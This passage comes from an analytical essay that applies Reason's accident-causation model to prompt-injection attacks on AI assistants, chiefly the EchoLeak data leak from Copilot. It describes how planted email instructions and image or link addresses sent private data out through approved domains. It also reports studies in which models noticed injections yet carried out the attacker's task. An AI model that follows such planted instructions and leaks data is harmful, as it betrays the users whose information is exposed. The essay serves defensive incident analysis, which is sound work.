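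Investigators can also study a weakness even when it does not cause an accident. Woods and Cook describe how Fitts and Jones did this in 1947, after official investigations had blamed pilots for a series of military crashes. Fitts and Jones found that pilots quite often misread certain instruments or operated the wrong control. Most of these errors did not end in a crash, because the pilots noticed them in time or nothing else went wrong. The cockpit layout was therefore a weakness whether or not an aircraft crashed. A comparable study of AI assistants would record how often outside text changes an answer during ordinary use, including when no data leaks.

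### Where to stop looking for earlier causes

Every latent condition has an earlier one behind it. Microsoft approved the Teams domain because Copilot's page needed images from it. Copilot had that page because Microsoft wanted a chat assistant, presumably because its competitors were building them. Woods and Cook observe that people usually stop at the nearest person who could have acted differently, which is too early. But an investigator who simply keeps going will end up blaming causes too remote to be useful.

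Explanations also become less certain as the chain of causes gets longer. The ATSB judges these chains link by link, so a staff roster can count as contributing to a ship's grounding if each step between them is probable. The bureau argues that this gives a richer picture of how an accident developed. But if an explanation has four links, each with a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is only 24 percent. An account that traces a missing filter rule back to competition between technology companies may therefore be plausible at every step but probably wrong as a whole.

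A workable rule is to trace conditions back only as far as there is evidence for them apart from the leak itself and an identifiable organisation could practicably have changed them. The ATSB uses similar limits, since its safety issues are matters over which an organisation has some control, and its investigators consider practicability. For EchoLeak, investigators would go back as far as Microsoft's list of approved domains and its decision to give the model outsiders' email alongside internal documents, but not to the invention of Markdown, which nobody can now practicably undo.

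Microsoft's managers could have resisted commercial pressure, but no public evidence shows that it affected this design. The investigator should stop there and record the question as open. The ATSB's category "other factors that increased risk" includes factors whose contribution the evidence cannot settle. Without such a category, a company could end an inquiry by keeping its records private.

How far an investigation needs to go also depends on which conditions the investigating organization could have changed. A customer examining its own part in the Rovo leak can stop at the services it connected and the settings it chose. Atlassian has to go further and explain why the search setting left the page-opening tool in place.

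### A safe feature that another feature makes unsafe

The rule is harder to apply to a useful feature that was safe until someone added another. The Teams service is a likely example. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a preview service, which fetches the content of a web address so that Teams can show it. An attacker could not have used it alone to steal Copilot's data, because they would already have needed the data to write it into the address. This changed once Copilot's page accepted Teams as a source of images and displayed images whose addresses came from a model with access to private data. The published accounts do not date these features, so their order is an inference, but the same difficulty can arise in any product that gains features over time.

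On the day of the attack, the preview service met all four requirements. Before Copilot existed, it would not have met the requirement about other triggers, because no trigger could have made it leak an assistant's data. The latent condition is therefore the combination of the preview service and Copilot, which began when Microsoft joined them. An investigator applying the stopping rule would stop at that decision, because the people building Copilot's page could have checked what the approved domains did, while the designers of the preview service could not have planned for an assistant that didn't exist yet.

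This answer would change if the preview service had been unsafe even without Copilot. A server that fetches any address for anyone can, for instance, give outsiders a path into an internal network. If the Teams service had no limits on which addresses it fetched or for whom, it had a latent condition of its own, and the search should continue to its designers. Ravia's account does not make clear whether it had such limits.

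It may be unreasonable to expect a company to check every combination of platforms. Rovo can connect to more than 50, and even 50 make 1,225 pairs. Reason also observed in 1990 that elaborate layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who control it. A team can instead check whether each new feature brings in outside text, gives access to private data or sends anything out, and then look closely at the features that complete a path from one to the next. This check was clearly practical in EchoLeak, because Aim Security's researchers found the Teams service by working through the approved domains from outside the company.

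## Which act, if any, is the active failure

Four events in a leak such as EchoLeak could count as the active failure: an attacker sends text containing instructions, a filter misses it, a user asks a question or clicks a link, and the assistant follows the instructions. Reason (1990) defines an active failure as an error or violation that causes immediate harm, generally but not necessarily committed by a front-line operator. *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a glossary entry on the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet site, similarly states that active errors "almost always" involve someone at the front line.

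For an attack by an outsider, the short answers are these:

| | Does the actor operate the system? | Is the act an error or a violation? | Does it do harm at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's input | No | Not an error; a violation only if that includes malice by outsiders | No, it waits until the assistant reads it |
| User's request or click | Yes | A request is neither; a click may be a small error | Almost |
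| Filter's miss | No, the filter is a defence | It resembles an error, but the filter worked as its makers built it | No, other defences remain |
| Assistant's compliance | Only if software can be an operator | Disputed | Yes |

### The attacker and the problem of malice

Reason's work on violations mostly concerned people who meant no harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, he called violations usually "deliberate but non-malevolent". People intend to break the rule but not to cause the bad result, unless they are terrorists or saboteurs. In one of his examples, British Rail prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to fasten unless the buffers were squeezed tight, so shunters stood there anyway, and some died every year.

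The same chapter lists twelve kinds of behaviour towards rules, two of them malicious. One is working to rule, in which staff follow every rule to the letter to cause disruption. The other is rule-breaking meant to do damage, which Reason called "malvention", short for malicious circumvention. His examples range from vandalism by teenage boys to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vandals and terrorists do not usually operate the systems they damage, so being outside the company does not by itself exclude an attacker's input from this list. Reason placed such acts mostly outside the scope of his book, but noted that vandalism was still a serious threat to railways in parts of Britain.

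Reason had good grounds for setting malice aside, because his explanations and remedies don't fit it. He reported a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64 percent of the variation in rule-breaking: whether people expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity, how capable they felt, and how well the work was planned. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20 percent. Reason therefore advised writing procedures that people can follow without losing time. That might have saved some railway shunters, but it would not stop someone who writes an email to steal data. An analyst can call the email a violation, but little of Reason's theory then applies to it.

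The attacker's input is not an error either, because Reason defines an error as a plan that fails. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's 2013 book *A Life in Error*, quotes a fuller definition that excludes failures due to "some chance agency". When data reach the attacker's server, the attacker's plan has succeeded. An attempt that the classifier blocks, or that needs a step the victim never takes, would be an error by this definition, but it would also be harmless.

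The email's timing also makes it a poor fit for an active failure, because it has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, which may be weeks after it arrives. It resembles a latent condition in this respect, but it isn't one, because it is not a weakness that a designer or manager left in the product.

In Reason's model, the input could also be the hazard, meaning the source of harm that defences hold back, or a local trigger. The choice depends on what the analyst thinks the defences are for. Reason's 1990 paper described the safety devices of industrial systems as protection against the "uncontrolled release of mass and energy". Private data are a little like the fuel in an industrial plant, because the company needs them for its work but they do harm if they get out. By this comparison, the data are the hazard and the email is the trigger. The link filter, at the end of the sequence,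 fits this view because it guarded against data going out. But Microsoft had also built a classifier to keep injected text away from the model, and for that defence the text was the hazard. The same email can therefore be the hazard for one defence and the trigger for another.

Researchers also use "hazard" in other senses. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents involving AI agents, which are assistants that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. They use "hazard" for whatever part of the agent's surroundings is blamed in a report, which in a prompt injection is the injected text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adopt the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. All of EchoLeak might count as one hazard under that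 definition, because no customer is known to have lost data. Neither usage matches Reason's, so two analysts who both write that "the hazard was the email" may mean different things.

### The user's request or click

Asking an office assistant about a sales figure is neither an error nor a violation, even though the user is the one person in the sequence who plainly operates the system and the leak soon follows the user's action. Darby repeats an example of Reason's in which falling space debris strikes someone crossing a street. The pedestrian doesn't reach the other side but has made no error, because the debris was outside their control. The Copilot user is even less at fault, since the question may get a good answer. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Security's statement that the attack worked without "relying on any specific victim behavior". This is slightly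 too strong, because the victim did have to use Copilot, but using it more carefully would not have reliably protected them.

A click is harder to classify. In the one-click version of the attack, the user means to open a source but sends data to a stranger. Reason described similar misreadings in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, another chapter of the 2008 book. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that point, and the risk grows when the right and wrong objects look alike. A malicious link in Copilot's answer looks like the many harmless ones before it, so the click may be an error of this kind, though the product makes the error very easy to commit. If the employer had forbidden staff to open such links, the click would be a violation. The case against the user is stronger in RovoBlast, where the crafted link came from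 outside rather than from the company's own assistant.

Reason sometimes used the term more loosely. At the start of his next chapter he conceded that "unsafe acts" was a poor label, because only the consequences decide whether an act is unsafe, and an act that is neither an error nor a violation can still turn out badly. He kept the label for "precedent and simplicity" and remarked that people sometimes call unsafe acts active failures. Taken literally, this would make the user's innocent question an active failure, along with almost any other act shortly before an accident, so the stricter 1990 definition is more useful here.

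### The filter's miss

Reason's catalogue of human error includes failing to detect a problem. Inspectors are more likely to miss a defect when they are tired, interrupted, or not expecting one in that place. EchoLeak seems similar, because its email was worded for the human recipient, while the classifier was meant to detect instructions to an AI.

Copilot's link filter had no rule for one form of Markdown link, so it would have missed that form every time, whereas an inspector who misses a crack on Friday might have found it on Monday. The gap had existed since Microsoft installed the filter. The miss on the day of the attack was a token, in Reason's sense, of that existing weakness, and counting it again as an active failure would count the same fault twice. The classifier is less predictable, since a small change of wording might have changed its output, but there too nobody did anything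 at the time. If an administrator had switched the filter off that morning to stop complaints about missing links, that act could have been an active failure.

### The assistant's compliance

The assistant's compliance is the closest match to an active failure on timing. The assistant reads the email, finds the private data and writes them into a web address, and the browser then sends them off. It also resembles a front-line operator, because it does work that a clerk might once have done. But Reason was writing about human failures, and in his list of triggers he listed technical faults separately from active failures. An analyst who regards Copilot as equipment would class its compliance as a technical fault.

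Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that avoids this choice. It draws on methods for investigating human error and sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, such as training, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The framework places cognitive errors closest to the incident and traces them to the other two groups, so these errors have roughly the same position as active failures in Reason's model.

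In their worked example, EchoLeak, they class the missing protection as a system factor because Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They class the email that the attacker planted in the inbox as a contextual factor. They are more tentative in classing Copilot's compliance as a cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to tell the malicious commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

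Nobody outside Microsoft can say which act, if any, was the active failure, because the public advisories leave out details that would show how and why Copilot complied. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators would need logs of the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. They would also need any reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer, to see what priority the model gave to the planted instructions. Documents and change logs for Microsoft's defences would help them judge the repair. Such records may not last. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If Microsoft had a similar rule, records of the tests that Aim Security reported in January would have expired well before the final fix in May, unless somebody had saved them.

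The missing evidence would help determine the right fix. If Copilot could not distinguish a stranger's text from its user's, Microsoft needed a better way to mark or separate the two. Better marking would have done little if Copilot could already distinguish them and followed the stranger's instructions anyway.

#### Can a model make an error by following instructions?

Ezell and colleagues treat a cognitive error as a visible flaw in what an agent does, measured against its intended task, and say the term implies no human-like mental state. This makes the classification workable, but it leaves out the question Reason asked first about any error, which was whether there was a prior intention to act. If there was none, he called the act involuntary and did not count it as an error.

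A more serious objection is that developers train these models to follow instructions. Reason also called harmful obedience "mispliance", or mistaken compliance. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in July 1988, the emergency procedure told the crew to gather near the top of the accommodation block, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, while some divers who went down to the bottom of the platform instead survived. The fault was in the procedure, not in the men who followed it. If Copilot's training amounted to a rule that it should follow the instructions in its input, its compliance was also a mispliance, and the training should be corrected.

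Developers train models to put the user's text first, so a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email departs from that training. Whether this is an error or the normal working of a badly designed product depends partly on how often it happens. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in one attempt out of 200, and a failure that rare can reasonably be called a lapse. If a model followed planted instructions nine times in ten, that would be its normal behavior, and noting its compliance would add little to a description of its design. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and nobody has published the rate for Copilot as it was in early 2025.

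#### Models that notice the attack and still act on it

Security writers also use the word "violation". Reddy and Gujral, explaining Aim Security's term "scope violation", write that the AI "was tricked into violating its trust boundary". This is a contradiction in Reason's vocabulary, because a violation is deliberate and someone who was tricked did not choose to break the rule. The second possibility that Ezell and colleagues left open, that the model identifies the attack and complies, sounds more like a real violation.

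Some evidence suggests that this happens. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the internal activity of eight models just before each began its reply. On kinds of attack, task and instruction that were not in the training data, the classifiers scored between 0.93 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore contained information that could have warned them, but this doesn't prove that they used it.

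Dong and colleagues then took 634 turns in which the classifier had detected an injection that Qwen3-8B, a small model, had just received. They had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning and action that followed.

- In 196 turns (31 percent), the reasoning never raised the risk.
- In 298 turns (47 percent), it recognised the risk but led to no effective defence.
- In 140 turns (22 percent), it rejected the injected task and the action was safe.

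Both of the possibilities for Copilot therefore occur in a single model. However, the middle group includes turns in which the model failed to guard against the attacker's task but did not carry it out. The test settings were also among the hardest available. Across the wider set of attacks, 24 percent succeeded against Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.5 percent against Kimi-K3 and 0.4 percent against GLM-5.2, both much larger models.

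Even where the reasoning mentions the danger, "violation" seems the wrong word. Reason's rule-breakers expected to gain something, such as time or an easier job, and nothing comparable appears in the failures that Dong and colleagues print. In one of them, a user wanted a well-rated French restaurant in Paris that opened on Sundays. The researchers had inserted a warning at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it not to carry out tasks from tool results. The model picked a suitable restaurant, but then emailed its notes to an outside address, which served the attacker's task. Reason would have called this a slip, a sound plan carried out wrongly, as when he spooned cat food into the teapot. The same kind of warning, inserted whenever the classifier detected an injection, cut successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47 to 3 percent in the hard settings, so developers can reduce the gap between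 noticing and acting. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, however, because it does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

The assistant's compliance is the strongest of the four candidates for an active failure, but only if the analyst counts software as an operator and measures its errors against what its user and developer wanted. An analyst who rejects either condition should conclude that EchoLeak had no active failure. That conclusion is legitimate because Reason allowed for accidents that arise from latent conditions without an active failure.

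### Hard cases

A good reason not to base the classification on the user's actions is that they can be removed while the rest of the attack stays the same. EchoLeak began as a one-click attack and became a zero-click attack when the researchers replaced a link with an image. If the click were the active failure, this change would have removed it, even though the email still had to fool the model and the model still followed the email's instructions. The user still had to ask the assistant a question, but an assistant that sorted incoming mail without waiting for a request could leak data without one.

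The sender could instead be a **researcher testing the product**, as actually happened when Ravia and colleagues built several versions of the attack and disclosed them to Microsoft. Copilot would have responded in the same way if a criminal had sent the same words. If malice makes the input an active failure, only the criminal's email counts as one, though both emails expose the same flaws. The researcher's email also does no harm if it extracts only data from a test account. Reason called unsafe acts of this sort "free lessons" because they do no harm but could have ended badly in other circumstances.

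Most of what is known about prompt injection comes from free lessons, meaning demonstrations that expose a weakness without doing harm. Wang and colleagues collected incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the world. The second figure could well be too low, because victims may never notice a quiet theft of data. Even so, a classification of prompt injections that fits criminals but not researchers would fit very few of the recorded cases.

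A malicious employee is the only attacker who can pass all three tests. Someone with a login who tells the assistant to send customer files to a private address operates the system, breaks a rule and does harm at once. This isn't prompt injection, because the user meant the instruction and the assistant correctly identified whose it was. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner. If the employee instead hides the instruction in a shared document for a colleague's assistant to find, the act is still an insider's violation, but it fails the timing test because, as with an outsider's email, the harm comes only after an assistant reads it.

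Whether the employee is a saboteur depends on their motive, which is an awkward test to apply. The US Coast Guard's *Violations*, a guide for accident investigators that cites Reason's 1990 book, lists sabotage as one type of violation and defines it by the purpose of causing damage. Its example is a ship's engineers who built a pipe to dump oily water overboard because their pay depended on low maintenance costs. The engineers wanted the money and the pollution was a by-product, so the example does not meet the guide's own definition. An employee who sells data fits the definition better, because the buyer pays for the transfer itself, but this employee may also wish the company no harm.

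The last case is an innocent document that happens to read like an instruction. In a hypothetical example, a software manual tells readers to email their log files to a support address. An assistant answering a technical question retrieves the page and sends the logs, which contain customers' names. This counts as a prompt injection because the user never meant the manual's text as an instruction. The manual's author has made no error, broken no rule and meant no harm, so it would be absurd to call the input the active failure, even though the assistant has done much the same thing as in EchoLeak.

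Wang and colleagues deal with this by recording an incident's root cause and its attacker, if any, separately. They choose as the root cause whatever lies closest to the agent's decision, so the manual and the malicious email could both come under "untrusted instruction" and differ only in the entry for the attacker. The presence of an attacker also seems easier to agree on than the root cause. A language model that reclassified the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first set of labels matched them on the presence of an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in 55.

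Compliance is not always wrong, either. In another test by Dong and colleagues, the user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow its instructions precisely. The file contained a notice of a rent increase and a request, added by an attacker, to change who received a regular payment. A good assistant would act on the landlord's notice and ignore the attacker's request, even though the user had told it to follow the instructions in the file. An investigator therefore can't decide whether the assistant made an error without knowing what the user would have wanted.

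## The argument for treating the attack as a trigger

Analysts who cannot agree on which act was the active failure can still use Reason's distinction. They can treat the attack as a local trigger, an event that combines with latent conditions to cause harm. The case for doing so joins Reason's advice on prevention to an observation about security:

1. Attacks are a standing feature of the environment, so a system that strangers can reach will sooner or later receive one.
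2. Nobody can foresee every form an attack will take.
3. People with access to a system can find its latent conditions before an attack.
4. Removing a latent condition prevents a whole class of incidents, including some that nobody has thought of.
5. Investigators should therefore concentrate on the conditions and treat the particular attack as replaceable.

Aim Security's email was a cause of the leak in the researchers' tests, because Copilot would not have leaked anything without it. But a differently worded email could have had the same effect, and no email could have worked if Copilot had been unable to send data out. The argument also doesn't depend on motive, because a criminal's email, a researcher's test and an innocent software manual can all be triggers.

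### From accidents to security breaches

The argument goes back to 2001, when Brostoff and Sasse applied Reason's model to computer security in *Safe and Sound*. They objected to the common description of users as the "weakest link", which they thought repeated an old mistake in accident research, blaming pilots and operators for errors that bad design had made likely. The paper contains most of the argument, though it discusses users more than attackers.

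Brostoff and Sasse anticipated the objection that accidents are unintended, while security breaches are often deliberate and so likely to happen again. They replied that the difference is much smaller if one assumes that the system exists in a "dangerous world" and looks at the breach from the victim's side. Crossing a street is dangerous whether a driver is careless or is trying to kill the pedestrian, and either way the pedestrian should cross when no cars are coming. Stepping out without looking is what they call an "unsecure act", and the lack of a footbridge is a latent failure.

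This is a good reply as far as precautions go. A footbridge protects people from both kinds of driver, and the council can build it without knowing which kind is on the road. But the example leaves out attackers who adapt, such as an assassin who waits at the far end of the bridge.

Brostoff and Sasse's longest example is a laptop stolen from Qualcomm's chairman after a presentation. They suppose that company rules required him to encrypt sensitive files and that he hadn't. If he never bothered with encryption, this was a routine violation. If he reasoned that nobody would touch the boss's laptop, which may be true at headquarters but not in a conference centre, it was a mistake. He might also have been distracted before encrypting the files, or have pressed the wrong button. They describe several conditions behind all these possibilities: encryption software that demanded too many passwords,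 a manager who hired no guard, a security department that had not checked the laptop, and a board that probably saw security as a financial burden.

Brostoff and Sasse's diagram lists a press call and a question session among the circumstances of the theft, but it has no entry for the thief. This treats the theft as a trigger, since any thief could have carried it out. The example illustrates a method, however, and is not an investigation. Brostoff and Sasse had no evidence of what the chairman did or thought, so sabotage was the only explanation they could rule out.

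Brostoff and Sasse admit that the categories can overlap even when the facts are clear. Many users of Unix, an operating system, ignored the login history it displayed when they signed in, so they would not notice that somebody else had used the account overnight. This could be an active failure, as a lapse of attention, or a routine violation, because users were presumably meant to read the history. It could also be a latent failure, since it made an intruder harder to catch. Brostoff and Sasse suggest applying every category and then choosing where to intervene according to the available money, time and skills. This is sensible advice for prevention, but it uses the categories to find possible repairs, not to settle what kind of cause something was. The argument about attacks can still hold, because it only requires separating an outsider's act from the weaknesses the outsider exploits.

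They also claim that every breach requires an unsecure act, and conclude that breaches are due to people inside the organisation even when outsiders or natural disasters start them. This is harder to defend. In EchoLeak, the employee who asked Copilot a question did nothing wrong, and the people who could have removed the weaknesses mostly worked for Microsoft, not for the customer. The claim holds only if "inside" includes the supplier and "act" includes design decisions made long before. The argument is stronger without this claim, which Reason did not need because he allowed for accidents without any unsafe act by front-line staff.

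### Storm-0558

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a precedent for an inquiry that began with an attack and ended with findings about an organisation. The board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, examined how hackers broke into email hosted by Microsoft, affecting 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board describes the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as affiliated with the Chinese government.

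The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft uses to mark login tokens as genuine, and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage linked to the procedure. It had not yet automated the task for consumer accounts, and it had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active. Even so, the key should have opened only consumer accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service listing consumer and business keys together, and it had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to distinguish them.

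According to the board, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, automated the process, or been alerted to old ones. The board also said that without the flaw in checking tokens, the hackers could not have reached the State Department or any other business or government customer. From these failings and others, it concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and it recommended that the company's leaders consider delaying new features until security had improved. Reason had described the same conflict between production and safety in 1990.

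Neither Microsoft nor the board found out how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an unknown quantum computer. The board could still identify conditions that mattered, because retiring the key would have made it useless however the hackers had stolen it. This is good evidence for treating the particular attack as replaceable.

The board still considered the missing explanation important. It called the loss of a key by unknown means "far more significant" than an explained loss, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the weakness. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that the key had probably come from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024. In the meantime, customers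 judged their own risk using a wrong explanation. An attack can be the best evidence of which weaknesses exist even if another attack could have taken its place had it been prevented.

The review also partly addresses the problem of hindsight. The board interviewed other large cloud companies and found that each technical safeguard it recommended was already used by at least one of them. Google, for example, had redesigned its login system after a 2009 hacking campaign that the board links to the same group. The safeguards were therefore feasible before 2023. The comparison was uneven, however, because the board examined Microsoft in depth after a known failure but relied largely on briefings from the other companies. The finding about culture also depends on adding up failings that the board says "might be understandable" individually. Applying that finding to EchoLeak would require separate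 evidence, even though Microsoft made both products.

### What became of the board

The board obtained its account of the outage and the abandoned key replacements because Microsoft cooperated. No comparable body has questioned the managers responsible for Copilot, and the board itself has not worked since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members during their fourth review, of Chinese intrusions into US telecoms networks. A former member said any replacements would probably have to start again (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). In May 2025, senators wrote to the homeland security secretary urging her to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

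Greene (2025) reports in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that by that September the administration had kept the executive order that created the board but had appointed nobody to it. Greene helped to design the board and later served on it, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. He credits the Storm-0558 review with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell staff to put security ahead of other priorities. He also lists faults in the board's design, including that it had no power to make a company cooperate.

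Two bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses and would examine near misses as well as successful attacks. Like the Australian investigators of transport accidents, the board would not assign legal fault. It would mainly examine attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it might not cover a flaw like EchoLeak, in which an outsider misuses an office assistant. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a second proposal, backed by members of both parties, which lawmakers put forward alongside safeguards for the government's own AI agents.

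### A similar priority without a chain of failures

Analysts can also give conditions priority over attacks without accepting Reason's Swiss cheese model. Nancy Leveson, who regards that model as a simple chain of events, developed a security method called STPA-Sec with William Young. It attributes losses to inadequate control over how the parts of a system interact, even when every part works as its designers intended.

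The analysis starts with the losses the organisation cannot accept and the system states that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, software or departments, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could result from giving it, from withholding it, from giving it too early, too late or out of order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The last step is to work out how these problems might arise, and the analysts consider deliberate attacks only at this step, alongside accidental causes.

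One common cause is a mismatch between the controller's information and the real state of the system. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, worked this way. The control system registered the centrifuges as turning more slowly than they were, so it ordered them to speed up when they were already at full speed. An accidental sensor fault could have led to the same order.

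For Copilot, the unacceptable loss would be private data reaching an outsider, and one harmful command would be a request for an outside URL containing that data. Analysts could write a constraint against this command before anyone had thought of EchoLeak's email. They would also have grounds to examine the Teams service that forwarded the data, even though it may have been working as designed. Reason's vocabulary is awkward here because it leads analysts to look for a hole in something.

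Young and Leveson give a practical reason for leaving attackers until last. A system probably has far fewer vulnerabilities than threats, and its owners have more control over the vulnerabilities. Their method depends on people to notice what is missing from the analysis, and when they proposed it they had not finished comparing it with conventional security testing. Their work supports the same priority as the argument from Reason, but they reached it by reasoning about design and did not show by experiment that it prevents more attacks.

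### Do the premises hold for AI assistants?

The evidence that attacks are a standing feature is mixed. Researchers demonstrate them constantly, but prompt injection is rare among the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. But the premise requires only that assistants be exposed to attack, and anyone can send an email to an assistant's user. Repeated attempts also make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, as for the most resistant model in the public competition, and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The premise is weaker for an assistant that reads only documents its owner has checked.

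Whether people can foresee an attack depends on how specific the description is. Nobody could have listed every wording that would get past Copilot's classifier. But indirect prompt injection was a familiar kind of attack well before EchoLeak, and Microsoft had built the classifier to stop it. The same is true of latent conditions. Engineers knew that links could carry data out, yet their filter missed one form of link.

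The argument therefore looks stronger than it is if it compares specific attacks with general weaknesses. In Reason's terms, that would be comparing tokens of attacks with types of weaknesses. Reason also thought some triggers were foreseeable. The real advantage of latent conditions is that they are part of the product, so its maker can examine and change them, whereas the attacker chooses the wording of an attack.

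#### Inspecting a trained model

Engineers can inspect parts of an assistant in advance, as Reason recommended. They can compare a setting or a piece of code with its purpose. For example, Microsoft's engineers could read the list of approved domains, and Atlassian's could check whether switching off web search also switched off the tool that opens pages.

A trained model is harder to inspect than a written procedure. An inspector can read a ferry's sailing procedure and see whether anyone has to confirm that the bow doors are shut. Whose instructions a language model will follow depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no single line states it. Even the developer has to estimate this tendency, mostly by testing.

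Tests cover only a sample of the attacks the model may face. Even if the 129 scenarios that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood were a random sample of future attacks, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because testers can include only attacks that somebody has devised. Classifiers like those of Dong and colleagues can detect that a model has encountered an injection, but they don't show whether it will follow the next one.

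Brostoff and Sasse's version of Reason's model depends on trustworthy hardware and software, and they acknowledged that some security experts doubted such equipment existed. In an AI assistant, nobody can fully trust the component that does the central work.

Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that the model may obey any text it reads. They then don't need to know how often it does so, and can check what private data it can reach and where it can send that data. Under this assumption, the premise holds for the system around the model, where most of the specific gaps in EchoLeak and Rovo were. It holds much less well for the model's own tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, a condition that nobody yet knows how to remove completely.

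#### How large a class does a repair prevent?

Repairs differ widely in how much they prevent. Teaching Copilot's filter to recognise one more form of link stops only the attacks that use that form. Blocking every outside image stops all leaks through images, whatever the email contains, but leaves links that a user might click. Keeping outsiders' email away from the model while it answers questions about internal documents prevents a larger class of attacks, because the attacker's instructions never reach the model, whichever route the data would have taken out. The premise that fixing a latent condition has a wide effect is true of the last repair and nearly false of the first, so an investigator cannot assume it holds whenever a flaw is called a latent condition.

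A repair can also create a new weakness. Microsoft's response to the outage left the 2016 key valid, which allowed Storm-0558 to use it, and the shared list of keys led to the flaw that let the group into government accounts. To judge how much a repair prevents, engineers have to count the weaknesses it adds as well as those it removes.

With these limits, the premises support concentrating on conditions when deciding what to change, but they don't justify discarding the details of the attack. An investigator who recorded only that "an attacker sent a malicious email" would omit the difference between Aim Security's SharePoint and Teams routes, which is evidence that the list of approved domains let data out in more than one way.

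## How an attacker who searches for weaknesses changes the model

Reason's Swiss cheese model depends on holes in the defences that "momentarily line up". In 1990 he called the chance of one isolated act getting through every defence of a well-protected system "vanishingly small". Perneger notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". The objection is that an attacker, unlike a tide or a cold night, can deliberately search for the alignment instead of waiting for it. For example, Aim Security's researchers found that their SharePoint route needed the victim's help, so they kept looking until they found a route through Teams.

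Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) reports security specialist Crispin Cowan's similar view that redundancy, meaning spare components or safeguards, can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need different protections.

### Chance and search

Suppose an assistant has four defences and each misses 10 percent of harmful inputs. If the misses are independent, an input that gets past one defence is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The chance of passing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is good protection against accidents, since a hazard that arose once a week would cause harm about once in 190 years.

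An attacker can try far more often than once a week. If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Sending the same email 10,000 times would not count as independent tries, because a fixed filter that stopped it once would stop it every time. The figure also assumes that nobody notices thousands of failed attempts and blocks the sender.

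The attacker does much better if they can test each defence separately. They vary the input until it passes the first defence, which takes 10 tries on average, then keep what worked and start on the second. Passing all four takes 40 tries on average. An attacker who can only test the whole system and see whether data came out would have a 0.4 percent chance of success in 40 tries. A fifth defence of the same quality would raise that attacker's average from 10,000 tries to 100,000, but would raise the average only from 40 to 50 for an attacker who can test each defence separately.

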